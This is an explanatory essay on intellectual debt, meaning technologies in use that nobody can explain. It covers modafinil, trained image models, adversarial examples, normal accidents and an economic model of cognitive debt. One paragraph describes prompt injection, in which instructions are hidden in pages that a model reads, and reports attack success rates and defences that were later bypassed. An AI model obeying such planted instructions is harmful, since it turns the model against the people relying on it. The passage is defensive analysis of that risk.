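# Intellectual Debt: The Risk of Accumulating Technologies That Nobody Can Explain

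## What intellectual debt is

Intellectual debt is the stock of answers and technologies that people use although nobody has explained how they work. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, named the idea in 2019, and his opening example was the leaflet in a box of modafinil, which the drug company Cephalon sells as Provigil. American doctors prescribe it to adults who are excessively sleepy because of narcolepsy, sleep apnoea or shift work. According to the current label, Cephalon's *PROVIGIL (modafinil) tablets, for oral use, C-IV* (2022), the mechanism by which the drug promotes wakefulness is unknown. The label that the American drug regulator, the FDA (1998), first approved had nearly the same sentence, except that it referred to the "precise" mechanism.

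"Unknown" slightly overstates the ignorance. Modafinil blocks the protein that clears dopamine, a signalling chemical, from the spaces between brain cells, and it had no waking effect on mice engineered to lack that protein. Cephalon takes this result to suggest that the waking effect depends on the protein. But a drug that cancels amphetamine's waking effect in rats by blocking dopamine's receptors did not cancel modafinil's, and Cephalon still gives the mechanism as unknown.

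The same label does explain how modafinil affects some other medicines. Modafinil weakly stimulates CYP3A, a family of liver enzymes that break down many medicines, so those medicines may become weaker in a patient who also takes modafinil. The label warns about contraceptives, a transplant drug and two sedatives for this reason. In volunteers who had taken modafinil for four weeks, total exposure to one of those sedatives, triazolam, fell by 59%. For this subject, an explanation is a causal account of how something works that predicts how it will behave when conditions change. The enzyme account lets a pharmacologist foresee problems with a medicine that nobody has yet tried alongside modafinil, but the dopamine findings don't support similar predictions about wakefulness.

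### Where the term comes from

Zittrain based his phrase on an older one from software. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham presented a conference report on WyCash, a large program for managing investment portfolios. He notes in his annotated list of publications, *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*, that this report introduced the debt metaphor. He needed to explain to his boss why the team kept rewriting its own program, and he chose a loan as the comparison because their product was financial software. Nielsen (2020), in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, quotes his later explanation that borrowed money lets you do something sooner, but you pay interest until you return it. In the 1992 passage, reproduced by the blogger chescosteve (2016), Cunningham counts every minute that programmers spend on code that is not quite right as interest, and says that enough of it can bring an entire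 engineering organisation to a standstill.

Programmers now mostly use "technical debt" to mean untidy code and the shortcuts behind it. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, extends the term well beyond Cunningham's case of code that a team ships for the first time. Cunningham's own meaning was narrower and more relevant to intellectual debt. A team ships an early version of a program, learns from it what the program should have been, and repays the loan by rewriting the program accordingly. O'Sullivan (2026) writes in *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI* that what the team owed was understanding. Cunningham also said that if a team only adds features and never reorganises its program, the program eventually contains no understanding and all the team's effort goes on interest.

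Zittrain extended the metaphor beyond software in two essays published a day apart. *The New Yorker* ran "The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking" on 23 July 2019, and the longer essay it was drawn from, *Intellectual Debt* (2019), followed on Medium. He lectured on the theme at Clare Hall, a Cambridge college, in January 2020, and Cambridge University Press published a handbook chapter based on the longer essay, also titled *Intellectual Debt* (2022), in October 2022. The argument predates ChatGPT by more than three years, and its machine-learning examples are systems that sort photographs and predict which patients will survive the year.

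He says the debt arises from "answers first, explanations later". He does not think taking it on is foolish, and says only a pedant would turn down a life-saving drug because its mechanism was a mystery. In his view, the debt builds up when people accept answers that work and make no independent attempt to find the theory behind them.

### What the metaphor carries over, and where it fails

Intellectual debt resembles a loan in two ways. People benefit immediately, as when a patient with narcolepsy takes a drug that keeps them awake before pharmacologists can explain how it works. But something may go wrong later, and nobody will know where to look for the cause.

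A loan also moves control from the future to the past. A family with a mortgage makes this year's decisions under terms it agreed to years ago. In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain thinks that answers without theory do something similar. For example, the designers of a self-driving car can decide long in advance whom it should put at risk if the brakes fail, a decision that drivers used to make when it happened.

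Other features of a loan have no counterpart in intellectual debt. It has no lender, so nobody checks whether the borrower can repay, and nobody can refuse further credit or write off what is owed. It also has no stated amount. Zittrain proposes a collective "balance sheet" to record where society relies on answers without theory, but nobody is close to having one. Finally, it has no due date. Aspirin was on sale for most of a century before anyone could explain how it worked, and some explanations may never come.

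Programmers have complained about the debt metaphor even in software, where it began. In *Technical Debt*, Fowler warns that it often misleads people, because shortcuts do not behave like a financial loan. Skimping on design saves time only while a program does fairly little. Once the program grows past a certain point, the poor design wastes more time than it saved. Teams reach that point within weeks, and those that keep taking shortcuts deliver later than they would have with more care. In ACCU's *Debt*, an essay for programmers, the writer finds it odd to call a dangerous or confusing system a debt and suggests a blunt scythe as a better comparison.

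A more serious problem with the term "intellectual debt" is that a missing explanation might never harm anyone, whereas a financial debt is a cost by definition. If modafinil keeps people awake for another fifty years and no harm comes from not knowing how it works, it is hard to say what anyone owed. The word "debt" assumes that something is owed, but we need evidence to know whether anything is, and how much.

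### Three kinds of debt

In June 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab popularized a third kind of debt, "cognitive debt". They used the term for what they took to be reduced mental engagement in people who had written essays with ChatGPT. It has since come to mean the broader gap between what a person or team produces or runs and what they understand. Programmers who argue about AI-written code also call this gap "comprehension debt".

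| | What is missing | Who goes without it | Typical case | How to repay it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual debt (Zittrain, 2019) | An explanation of why something works | Everybody | A drug with no known mechanism | Research |
| Technical debt (Cunningham, 1992) | A design that reflects what its builders have since learned | The organisation that maintains the system | A bank's central software after decades of patches | Rewriting |
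| Cognitive debt (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) | A grasp of one's own work | The person or team concerned; others may well have it | A student who cannot recall the essay she handed in | Study |

Writers do not always distinguish the three. O'Sullivan argues that generative AI has made intellectual debt routine, but his main worry is that a student's essay or an analyst's report no longer shows that its author understood the subject. The table defines that as cognitive debt. Somebody else may understand the subject well, and the author could learn it by reading, whereas nobody can look up the mechanism of modafinil because it is still unknown.

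### Four ways of not understanding

"Nobody understands it" covers at least four conditions, and the remedy for one is often useless for another.

No one has ever known how modafinil keeps people awake. Only new research can explain it, and no one can predict when that will happen.

How a microwave oven works is *known elsewhere*. Most owners could not explain how it heats soup, but engineers can, and a curious owner could learn in an afternoon. Society therefore has no intellectual debt for the microwave oven. Relying on knowledge held elsewhere can still be dangerous, mainly when an operator has to act within seconds and no engineer is present.

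Explanations can also be *forgotten*. Suppose an office's annual budget spreadsheet multiplies one column by 1.07. The colleague who entered that figure had a reason for it, but she has retired. Banks have the same problem on a larger scale. Zittrain notes that their core systems still run on COBOL, a programming language from the 1960s that most universities no longer teach, and that relearning how those systems work is daunting. But because an answer once existed, people can start by searching old files or calling the retired colleague.

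The last condition is *known in parts*. A house might have a thermostat, a boiler timer and an app that buys electricity when it is cheap. Each follows a simple rule that its manual describes correctly, yet every few weeks the heating goes off at four in the morning for a reason that is in none of the manuals. To find it, somebody has to study the three devices together, and perhaps no manufacturer considers that its job. Zittrain makes the related point that technical debt usually belongs to whoever looks after a particular system, while intellectual debt can build up between systems that nobody formally connected.

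A technology is a pure case of intellectual debt only if nobody has ever been able to explain it. A technology whose explanation everybody has forgotten also counts, at least until somebody reconstructs it. So does a combination whose parts people understand separately, though only the explanation of the whole is missing. A device that specialists understand does not count, even if it baffles its users. These distinctions matter most when weighing evidence. If a pilot crashes because he misreads an instrument that its makers understand completely, the crash is a reason to train pilots, but it is very little evidence about whether drugs without a known mechanism are dangerous.

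### Why a trained model belongs on the list

Zittrain thought machine learning had turned an old habit of drug discovery into a problem for society at large. A machine-learning model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, of which large models have billions. Its builders start with arbitrary weights instead of writing rules for recognising a cat. They feed in a photograph that a person has labelled, and the formula produces a guess. A second formula, the loss *L*, measures how wrong the guess was. The computer uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight *w* to reduce the loss, then makes a small change in that direction: *w* becomes *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a small step size. It repeats this with many photographs until the model also guesses well on pictures that weren't used in training. Training for language models such as those behind ChatGPT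 begins with the same loop, using the next fragment of a text in place of the label.

The builders can describe every step of that procedure, but they generally cannot say why the finished model called a particular photograph a cat. Zittrain's example is Google's image recogniser Inception, whose makers know how they built it but not how it gets a given image right. Secrecy is not the cause, since an engineer can print out every weight and multiplication that led to the word "cat". The printout accounts for only that output, and running the model again would do the same for the next photograph. Neither gives an account of the whole model that would let the engineer predict which unusual photographs it will get wrong. An explanation should allow such predictions, as the CYP3A account of modafinil does. The engineer cannot ask a designer about the individual weights either, because nobody picked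 them for a reason.

Zittrain acknowledged that some methods produce models that can give explanations, sometimes with a loss of accuracy, but he called them rare exceptions. Interpretability research tries to reduce this part of the debt by explaining what happens inside a trained model.

### The claim to test

Zittrain worries that technologies nobody can explain are accumulating. People have long used things they cannot explain, which is no cause for alarm by itself, but he writes that machine learning carries a "quiet, compounding price". His three reasons concern unusual situations, interactions between systems, and a drift of research away from theory.

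His claim can be stated more precisely. Let *N* be the number of unexplained technologies in use and *H* the harm a society should expect from them in a year. If each technology adds its own risk *h* without affecting the others, then *H* = *hN*, and doubling the number of technologies doubles the harm. The claim being tested is that *H* grows faster than *N*, so that doubling the number more than doubles the harm. This would happen if the debt compounds, meaning that existing unexplained technologies make further debt or further harm more likely.

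Even if the claim is false, unexplained technologies could still hurt people in proportion to their number. The claim is also hard to test, because there is no agreed way to count unexplained technologies, and a drug and a trading algorithm are hardly equivalent units. Most of the evidence will therefore concern the mechanisms that would make the harm compound, and much less will concern how total harm grows with the number of technologies.

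Much policy still depends on the answer. If harm rises only in proportion to the number of unexplained technologies, a regulator can judge each new drug or model separately and approve those whose benefits exceed their risks, without also assessing their combined risk. If harm rises faster than that, each approval could be justified on its own even though the approvals together were a mistake.

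## Why the debt might compound

The harm from intellectual debt compounds only if each new technology makes the others more dangerous or makes the debt harder to repay. Zittrain's three reasons for worry (unusual situations, unplanned interactions and a drift away from theory) could all be sound even if neither happens.

### Failures on unusual inputs

People can test a system they cannot explain, but the tests cover only situations that someone thought of or that happened to be in the data. The system will eventually encounter a situation unlike any of these, and without an explanation nobody can predict whether it will work.

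Zittrain's main evidence is the adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a trained model get it wrong. In 2017, MIT students changed the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that people saw no difference, but Google's image recogniser labelled it guacamole. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the recogniser labelled a rifle from almost every angle.

Attackers can find such images with the same calculus that builders use in training. They keep the weights fixed and change the photograph to increase the loss, within a limit so small that people rarely notice the change. In a common test on tiny photographs, each colour value runs from 0 to 255 and may change by at most 8. A model's "robust accuracy" is the share of test images that it still labels correctly under any change within the limit. Nobody can try every possible change, so researchers estimate the figure with several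 strong attacks, and the estimate may be too high.

Builders have since made models harder to fool, mainly by adding attacked images to the training data, but have not solved the problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0% under attack. The most robust of the four networks whose images it displays labels 71.07% correctly under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that on larger photographs, with a limit of 4, attacks reduce the accuracy of the best of four hardened models from 79.7% to 62.3%.

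Claims to have solved the problem of adversarial attacks deserve caution. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences that other researchers later bypassed. It also predicts that fewer defences for language models will be tested this way, because attacking these models takes more resources, so a defence may remain unbroken only because nobody has tried hard to break it. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), there is still no satisfactory defence for deployed systems that handle both text and images.

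Zittrain expected a model with a theory of whiskers and ears to be harder to fool, or at least to make only the mistakes that people make. Reznik and colleagues tested how closely hardened models' labels match people's. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two hardened models would label it differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels. Each model's label matched an individual participant's choice about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of the other participants matched that person's choice at least 85% of the time.

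The four models' average score of 50% sounds worse than it is, because the test guaranteed it. Whenever two models disagreed and a person picked one of their two labels, exactly one of the models matched that person. A fairer comparison uses 17 other hardened models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Even models that resist tiny alterations sort odd pictures differently from people, so human intuition about which pictures are difficult may be a poor guide to where a model will fail.

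Language models have made the problem harder to define. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have largely failed to solve even the simpler problem of small changes to images that fool a model. With text, an attacker can write anything, and people disagree about which answers count as harmful. A common attack is prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read. The International AI Safety Report (2025) found that such attacks succeeded less often as 2025 went on. But Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. Attackers could reach that rate even if single attempts rarely worked, since ten independent attempts with a 7% chance each would succeed at least once about half the time.

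Researchers have begun to reduce this part of the intellectual debt. Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for why small changes to an image can fool a network. Each tiny photograph in their test consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of cats vary in only about ten or twenty independent ways. The images that an ordinary network classifies as cats with high confidence vary in about 3,060, and most of them look like noise to a person. Because this set extends in almost every direction, it comes close to every other picture, so a slight change to a photograph of a dog can make the network classify it as a cat.

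Across 18 networks, those that were harder to fool also had sets with fewer dimensions. Nobody had trained the networks to shrink those sets, so it is unclear whether doing so would make a network robust. Even if the geometric explanation is correct, it does not by itself make the networks harder to fool.

Adversarial examples support Zittrain's point that a model can pass its tests and still have serious weaknesses. They are weaker evidence that the debt compounds, because they usually need an attacker, and if each model has its own separate flaw, flaws grow only in proportion to the number of models. However, models may share flaws. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples in image-recognising networks, found that many of the images that fooled one network also fooled others trained separately.

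Shared flaws make failures happen together, which engineers call common-mode failure. They do not raise the average number of failures, so they increase total harm only if simultaneous failures are worse than separate ones. This is the case when a hospital uses one scan-reading model to check another. If both models misread the same odd scan, the second will not catch the first one's error.

### Interactions that nobody planned

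AI systems take in data from the world and produce data that other AI systems take in. Zittrain worries that the systems' owners may never have agreed to connect them and may not know they are connected. In his example, a used book on fly genetics was on sale at Amazon in 2011 for just over $1.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen watched the price for several days and worked out why. One seller set its price each day at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival set its own at 1.27059 times the first seller's. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.27, so a $100 book would pass $1.7 million after 41 rounds.

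Each bookseller's pricing rule is harmless by itself, and a schoolchild could explain both. As with the house whose heating goes off at four in the morning, people could understand each part of the system separately. Zittrain also cites failures at a bank, an aircraft maker and a stock exchange, and expects thousands of interacting machine-learning models to be much less predictable than two booksellers. That seems plausible, because Eisen recovered the sellers' rules by dividing one price by another, and nobody could recover the rules of two trained models that way.

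### How fast interactions multiply

Zittrain writes that as drugs with unknown mechanisms proliferate, the number of tests needed to find harmful interactions "must scale exponentially". This is true only if testers have to try every possible combination of drugs.

There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs among *n* technologies, because each can pair with *n* − 1 others and halving the total avoids counting every pair twice. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations, because each technology is either in a combination or out of it. If each technology interacts with five others, there are only 5*n*/2 links.

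| Technologies | Links if each touches five others | Possible pairs | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 250 | 4,950 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 499,500 | about 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

Only the last column grows exponentially. Pairs grow roughly with the square of *n*, so ten times as many technologies make about a hundred times as many pairs. That growth would still be enough for the debt to compound. But if each technology has five links, ten times as many technologies make ten times as many links, and the harm from interactions grows only in proportion to the number of technologies.

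Medicine is probably closer to the five-link case than Zittrain suggests, because nobody takes every drug on the market. A patient on two drugs has one pair that could interact, a patient on five has ten, and a patient on ten has 45. A new drug adds risk for people who take it with something else. If doctors prescribe it in place of an older drug, the number of pairs each patient takes stays the same.

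Software might be different, since a program can easily pass its output to any number of others. Zittrain gives a reason to expect dense connections but doesn't measure their density. The number of links can also be a poor guide to how far a fault spreads. If 100 programs rely only on the same language model, they have just 100 links, far fewer than 250, yet a fault in the model reaches every program.

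Knowing how medicines interact can reduce the number of tests needed to find which ones clash. Suppose medicines could interfere with one another only through ten enzymes, in the way that modafinil affects other drugs through CYP3A. A laboratory could test each medicine once against each enzyme and then work out which pairs would clash. For 100 medicines, this would take 1,000 tests, compared with 4,950 to test every pair. For 1,000 medicines, it would take 10,000 instead of 499,500. With only ten medicines, testing the 45 pairs directly would be quicker than running 100 enzyme tests. Not knowing the mechanism therefore creates extra work only once the laboratory has enough medicines to test, and that work grows rapidly as more are added.

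### Finding the fault

An interaction does more damage if nobody can trace it. Suppose a signal passes through a chain of 100 parts and comes out wrong because one has failed. A technician who knows what the signal should look like at every point measures it after part 50. If it is already wrong, the fault is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. Each check roughly halves the candidates, so she needs at most seven checks to find the failed part.

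Her colleague does not know what the signal should look like along the way, so he can only replace one part at a time and see whether the output improves. He will need about 50 replacements on average, and may need as many as 100. In a chain of 1,000 parts, he may need 1,000 replacements, while she needs ten checks.

If every part works but two of them are incompatible, replacing either with an identical part changes nothing, so her colleague has 4,950 pairs to consider. She still has far fewer possibilities to check. She can find the later of the two parts in seven checks, because the signal goes wrong there, and then at most 99 earlier parts could be its partner.

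People can also search quickly without understanding a system. With a full set of good spares, her colleague could replace 50 parts at once, keep halving the search, and find a single failed part in about seven steps too. Programmers do the same when they "bisect" a program's history. If the program worked 100 changes ago and fails now, they test the version halfway between, then halve again. They don't need to know how the program works, but they do need old versions, a way to rerun the failure, and permission to switch things off. A missing explanation does the most harm when people can't experiment like this, as with a live stock market or a company's system that depends on parts other companies own.

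### Normal accidents

Even a short search takes too long if the damage spreads within seconds. The American sociologist Charles Perrow addressed this problem in his normal accident theory, which he developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought that some systems combine two dangerous properties, complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways that operators did not expect and cannot see at the time. Tight coupling means that parts are linked so directly that a fault in one reaches the others before anyone can step in. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they result from how people built the system, even if they rarely happen.

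Perrow illustrated this with a bad morning. A cracked coffee pot makes a woman late for a job interview, and in her hurry she locks her keys indoors. She has lent her spare key to a friend. Her neighbour's car has broken down, and a dispute has stopped the buses, so other people have taken all the taxis. She had several backups, but the dispute took away two of them at once. If she could move the interview to the afternoon, none of this would matter much.

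Tight coupling and complex interactions do not always occur together. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university has many complex interactions, but a problem in one department can usually wait. Perrow thought managers would fail to control a system with both properties. Its operators would need freedom to improvise when something surprised them and strict, rehearsed procedures when a fault spread fast, and he doubted that any organisation could provide both. Adding safety devices does not solve the problem, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

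Intellectual debt contributes to complex interaction because people can't easily foresee the effects of a part they cannot explain. Engineers, not the debt, tighten the coupling when they choose to let opaque systems act on each other's outputs without waiting for a person.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley answered Perrow by studying organisations that seemed likely to have frequent disasters but did not, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, orders follow rank in routine work, but in an emergency whoever knows most decides, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, duplicate important checks and reward people for reporting their own mistakes. In the Berkeley group's view, these crews combine the strict procedure and improvisation that Perrow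 thought incompatible.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Perrow held that a serious accident will happen eventually, and no number of safe years can refute that. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), found that American nuclear weapons had a series of near-accidents despite their good safety record. But the total harm a society should expect depends heavily on whether "eventually" means ten years or a thousand, and Perrow's theory gives no rate.

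The Berkeley group's reply is also less reassuring when nobody can explain the technology. An aircraft carrier's crew practises for years on equipment that changes slowly and that its engineers understand. A team that relies on an AI model may have to learn how it behaves all over again every few months, when the supplier replaces it with a new one that nobody at the supplier can explain either. The team can still copy some of the crew's habits, such as letting junior staff halt the work.

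### Systems that nobody oversees

Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge who previously led a team at Amazon, thinks Zittrain puts too much weight on the single opaque model. In his lecture *Intellectual Debt and the Death of the Programmer* (2020), he says engineers can usually manage one model if they know what it is for. They can monitor its accuracy, retrain it, and change one input at a time to see how the output responds. If they neglect this work, he would call the result technical debt, because it comes from a failure of maintenance. He thinks the lasting problem is the interaction between many components after people have forgotten what each was for.

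Large software companies divide a big task into small ones and give each to a team of perhaps four to ten people. This practice, called separation of concerns, reduces how much people have to coordinate. If 100 engineers all had to coordinate with one another, they would have 4,950 working relationships. Ten teams of ten that deal with each other only as teams have 495, with 450 inside teams and 45 between them. This works because nobody has to know what happens inside another team. Lawrence argues that, for the same reason, nobody is concerned with the system as a whole.

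In practice, one veteran engineer often comes closest to knowing the system. Lawrence calls him Lancelot, after King Arthur's most trusted knight. Managers notice that changes he has not approved tend to break the system, so they send him every change, until he has too much to do and loses track of the system too. Unlike a civil engineer, who can look at a half-built bridge, he has no physical structure to inspect.

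Teams install machine learning models as if they were ordinary software, so other teams may not know a model is there. The model becomes outdated as the population it describes changes, and using the model on a large scale can itself cause that change. Teams also reuse components for purposes their makers never considered, which Lawrence calls "the death of the programmer". Suppose one team builds a model that predicts who will pay a bill late, so the company can send reminders. Another team then uses the model's predictions to refuse loans. The first team's fairness checks are then of little use, and that team may never learn about the loans.

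The debt could compound here because each undeclared use adds a link and makes Lancelot's picture of the system less accurate, which makes the next fault harder to find. Lawrence bases this on experience and reasoning, and did not measure how often it happens. He also thinks people can repay the debt. He proposes that every component declare its inputs and outputs in a shared language, so that software can trace what influenced a decision. His team at Amazon built one, Milan, which is now freely available.

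In a later lecture, *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era*, Lawrence describes the debt as a failure of accountability, in which an organisation can no longer explain why it made a decision or safely change how it makes decisions. He again blames the division of work into parts, which makes the organisation faster but hides failures of the organisation as a whole unless someone deliberately pays for audits and reviews.

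### Fewer people looking for explanations

Zittrain considers the drift away from basic science the most profound of his three worries. A company can sell an answer without any theory behind it. Companies also hold much of the most useful data, and if they keep their answers and tools secret, the academics who would most like to find the theory may not know there is anything to explain. When public funders reward answers too, university scientists have a reason to put answers ahead of theory. Zittrain quotes a protein-folding researcher who complained that the most prestigious papers in his field tended to have very large data sets, while conceptual papers earned far less credit.

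If he is right, the debt would compound in the ordinary financial sense, growing while repayments shrink, even if no two technologies ever interacted.

But unexplained answers can also attract scientists. Zittrain says that a record of the debt could set a research agenda, and the explanation of aspirin has given chemists leads for better painkillers. Salvatore and Ganguli work in a department of applied physics, and the unexplained failures of image recognisers led them to a basic question about geometry. A few examples cannot establish a trend in either direction. We would need to know how many unexplained answers come into use each year and how many old ones scientists explain, the sort of figures Zittrain's missing balance sheet would record.

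Without a theory, it is also harder to tell a real relationship from a coincidence. One hundred unrelated quantities form 4,950 pairs, and with the usual threshold of one false positive in twenty, about 250 of those pairs will seem related by chance. Zittrain mentions the almost perfect correlation between Maine's divorce rate and the amount of margarine Americans ate. Anyone with a theory of divorce would rule out margarine. Testing the correlation on new data would probably expose it too, but someone would have to think of running the test.

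### Essays that no longer show understanding

O'Sullivan worries that essays and reports no longer show their authors' understanding. This concern applies even where somebody does have the explanation. He says institutions used to take on intellectual debt deliberately and for narrow purposes, because someone had to acquire a system, fit it into the work and decide what to ask it. With generative AI, people take on this debt in almost any task that involves writing.

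Others share his worry. A university teacher writes in *University students who always turn to AI to fix things* (The Irish Times, 2026) that it is getting harder to assume that submitted work reflects a student's own thinking. *AI can spare us the frustration of thinking* (The Journal) tells a second-hand story about a chief operating officer who sent a colleague detailed comments on his long report and then asked what he thought of it himself. The colleague had no view, because he had generated the report with AI and never read it.

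These are opinions and an anecdote. O'Sullivan also cites an analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, which found an abrupt rise after 2022 in words that language models use unusually often. The rise suggests that many scientists use the models to write, but a scientist who gets help with her English may still understand her results.

Cognitive debt of this kind could also hide intellectual debt. Suppose a machine fails and an engineer submits a confident report on the cause, based on a plausible story from a language model that she did not check. Her manager assumes she investigated the failure, so the company records it as explained and stops looking for the cause. If the story is wrong, the next engineer builds on a false explanation, which may be worse than having none.

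People could bluff before 2022 too, and managers have other ways to find out what someone knows. The teacher in The Irish Times sometimes starts a seminar by asking each student to reconstruct the argument of the week's reading from memory in a few sentences. A manager could test the engineer the same way, if the manager understands enough to recognise a bad answer.

### When the debt compounds

The harm from unexplained technologies adds up rather than compounds when people use them separately or in small, stable groups, and can stop using one without affecting the others. A patient who gets a rash from modafinil can stop taking it, and the number of other drugs with unknown mechanisms doesn't affect her. Harm from software also just adds up if each new program interacts with a fixed number of others and a person has time to stop a fault before it spreads.

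The debt compounds only if at least one further condition holds, and each condition would leave different evidence. If new technologies connect to a growing share of the old ones, the average number of links per system should rise. If opaque systems serve as each other's backups and share the same flaws, accident reports should show backups failing together. If the debt is making faults harder to trace, engineers should need more time to find the cause of a failure as their systems grow, even when they have good records and spare parts. And if answers are displacing research, the share of technologies that scientists eventually explain should fall.

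A single company could move from one situation to the other without noticing. Suppose it has 20 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), and each reads and writes only its own files. Adding 20 more would roughly double the risk. But if all the agents read and write one shared customer database, any agent can change what the others see. Going from 20 agents to 40 would then raise the number of pairs that could interact from 190 to 780. Most of those pairs may be harmless, but nobody can tell which ones without testing them or understanding the agents.

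## Models and scenarios of society-wide harm

A company has a problem if its 40 AI agents can interfere with one another in hundreds of ways, but that doesn't necessarily put a whole society in danger. Anyone who argues that society is in danger has to say what builds up across it, how fast it grows and how it causes damage. Several economists have tried to do this with equations, which show what must be true for harm to grow faster than its causes. Other writers have described scenarios, which cover more of society but are harder to check. None set out to model intellectual debt exactly, so much of the harm they describe may have causes other than missing explanations, such as competition.

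### Risk that grows in quiet years

*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026), a preliminary working paper dated June, presents a model in which people become more confident as their situation becomes more dangerous. Each person has cognitive capital, *k*, which is their ability to reason and check things without AI, and cognitive debt, *b*, which is the stock of work they produced with AI and could not reproduce, verify or correct by themselves.

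Each period, which can be thought of as a year, a person chooses what share *a* of the demanding steps in their work to hand to AI. They also choose an amount *x* of deliberate practice, such as deriving a result by hand. Two equations then give next year's skill and debt:

*k*′ = (1 − δ)*k* + ℓ(1 − *a*) + ν*x*

*b*′ = (1 + *r*)*b* + *d*(*a*) − ρ*x*

People forget a fraction δ of their skill. They regain ℓ(1 − *a*) by doing steps themselves and ν*x* by practising. Existing debt grows at an interest rate *r*, handing work to AI adds *d*(*a*) to it, and practice reduces it by ρ*x*.

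In normal times, AI multiplies what a skilled person can produce. But in periods of stress, such as an AI outage or a problem unlike anything the AI has handled, people lose output in proportion to their debt. Meng shows that sensible people will still take on some debt, because the benefit is immediate while the harm comes later and falls partly on others.

Meng then divides everyone's total debt by their total skill to get a ratio called leverage. The probability of a crisis rises with leverage. It also rises when a few suppliers dominate the AI market, because people who use the same systems can make the same mistakes at the same time.

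Nobody in the model can see leverage or the true risk, so people judge the risk by how often crises have happened. After each quiet year they lower their estimate by a fixed fraction, and the safer they feel, the more work they hand to AI. Meng took this pattern from the American economist Hyman Minsky, who thought long calm periods encourage borrowers and banks to take on dangerous debts.

### An illustrative run

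An example with illustrative numbers, which do not come from Meng, shows how the equations behave. Skill starts at 100, and each year people lose 3% of it and gain 1 unit. Debt starts at 0, and each year it grows by 5% and people add 2 units without repaying any. The chance of a crisis in a given year is 1 − exp(−0.5 × leverage²), one of the forms that Meng's theory allows. An observer initially puts the yearly risk at 5% and cuts that estimate by a tenth after every year without a crisis.

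| Year | Skill | Debt | Leverage | Actual yearly risk | Believed yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 90.6 | 11.1 | 0.12 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 82.5 | 25.2 | 0.30 | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| 15 | 75.6 | 43.2 | 0.57 | 15% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 69.6 | 66.1 | 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% |

The observer overestimates the risk at first, because there is hardly any in the early years. The actual risk passes the believed risk in year 8, and by year 20 it is about 60 times the believed risk. Between years 10 and 20, leverage roughly triples while the actual risk rises eightfold, so in this example the risk grows faster than the debt. The example keeps people's use of AI constant, but in Meng's full model people would hand over more work as they grew more confident, and leverage would rise faster.

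### What the result depends on

Much of the danger in year 20 comes from the 5% interest. Without it, the risk that year would be about 15% instead of 36%. Meng assumes, rather than derives, that the debt compounds. The reasoning is that one gap in a person's understanding makes the next more likely, as when a pupil who never learned fractions struggles with algebra. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the rate. Some of the debt also disappears by itself, for example when a company retires a program that none of its staff understood.

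Repayment matters at least as much. If people repaid 1 unit a year in the example, the risk in year 20 would be about 11%, even without counting any skill the practice restored. If they repaid 2 units a year, debt would never build up. People in Meng's model choose to practise, but the proof that leverage rises throughout a quiet period leaves practice out of both equations.

The eightfold rise in risk also depends on squaring leverage. Without the square, the yearly risk would rise from 14% in year 10 to 38% in year 20, which is less than a threefold increase, while leverage more than triples. Meng's general conditions can't be used to determine which curve is right, because no function can meet them all. They require the probability of a crisis to curve upwards at every level of leverage and also to level off at 100%. Expected losses could still grow faster than leverage for a while, because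 a larger debt makes each crisis worse as well as more likely.

Meng's own simulation violates a condition of the paper's theory. It sets interest at 10% and assumes that people value next year's costs at 95% of this year's. The theory requires the discount factor (0.95) multiplied by the growth factor of debt (1.10) to be less than 1, but the product is 1.045. With those values, Meng's formula for the future cost of a unit of debt gives a negative number, as if debt were an asset.

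In Meng's model, the estimate of risk falls only if people make the mistake of looking solely at the record of past crises and ignoring what they could know about the system. Meng's introduction attributes the fall to rational Bayesian updating, which means revising a belief by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. Later, however, Meng calls the rule adaptive and concedes that a true Bayesian who understood how leverage raises risk would not necessarily become more confident.

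That record would often correct them, because the chance of no crisis in years 1 to 20 is only about 10% in the example. A crisis in year 10 would raise the observer's estimate from 1.7% to about 11.6%, almost twice the actual risk in year 11.

Meng answers that people may not use the warning well. If their employers still demand the same output after a crisis, they may use even more AI to patch the errors that AI made, which Meng calls a "false-correction loop". This happens only if the pressure to produce now outweighs the value of recovering lost skill. Meng has no data on how often that is the case, and the rest of the model isn't fitted to data either.

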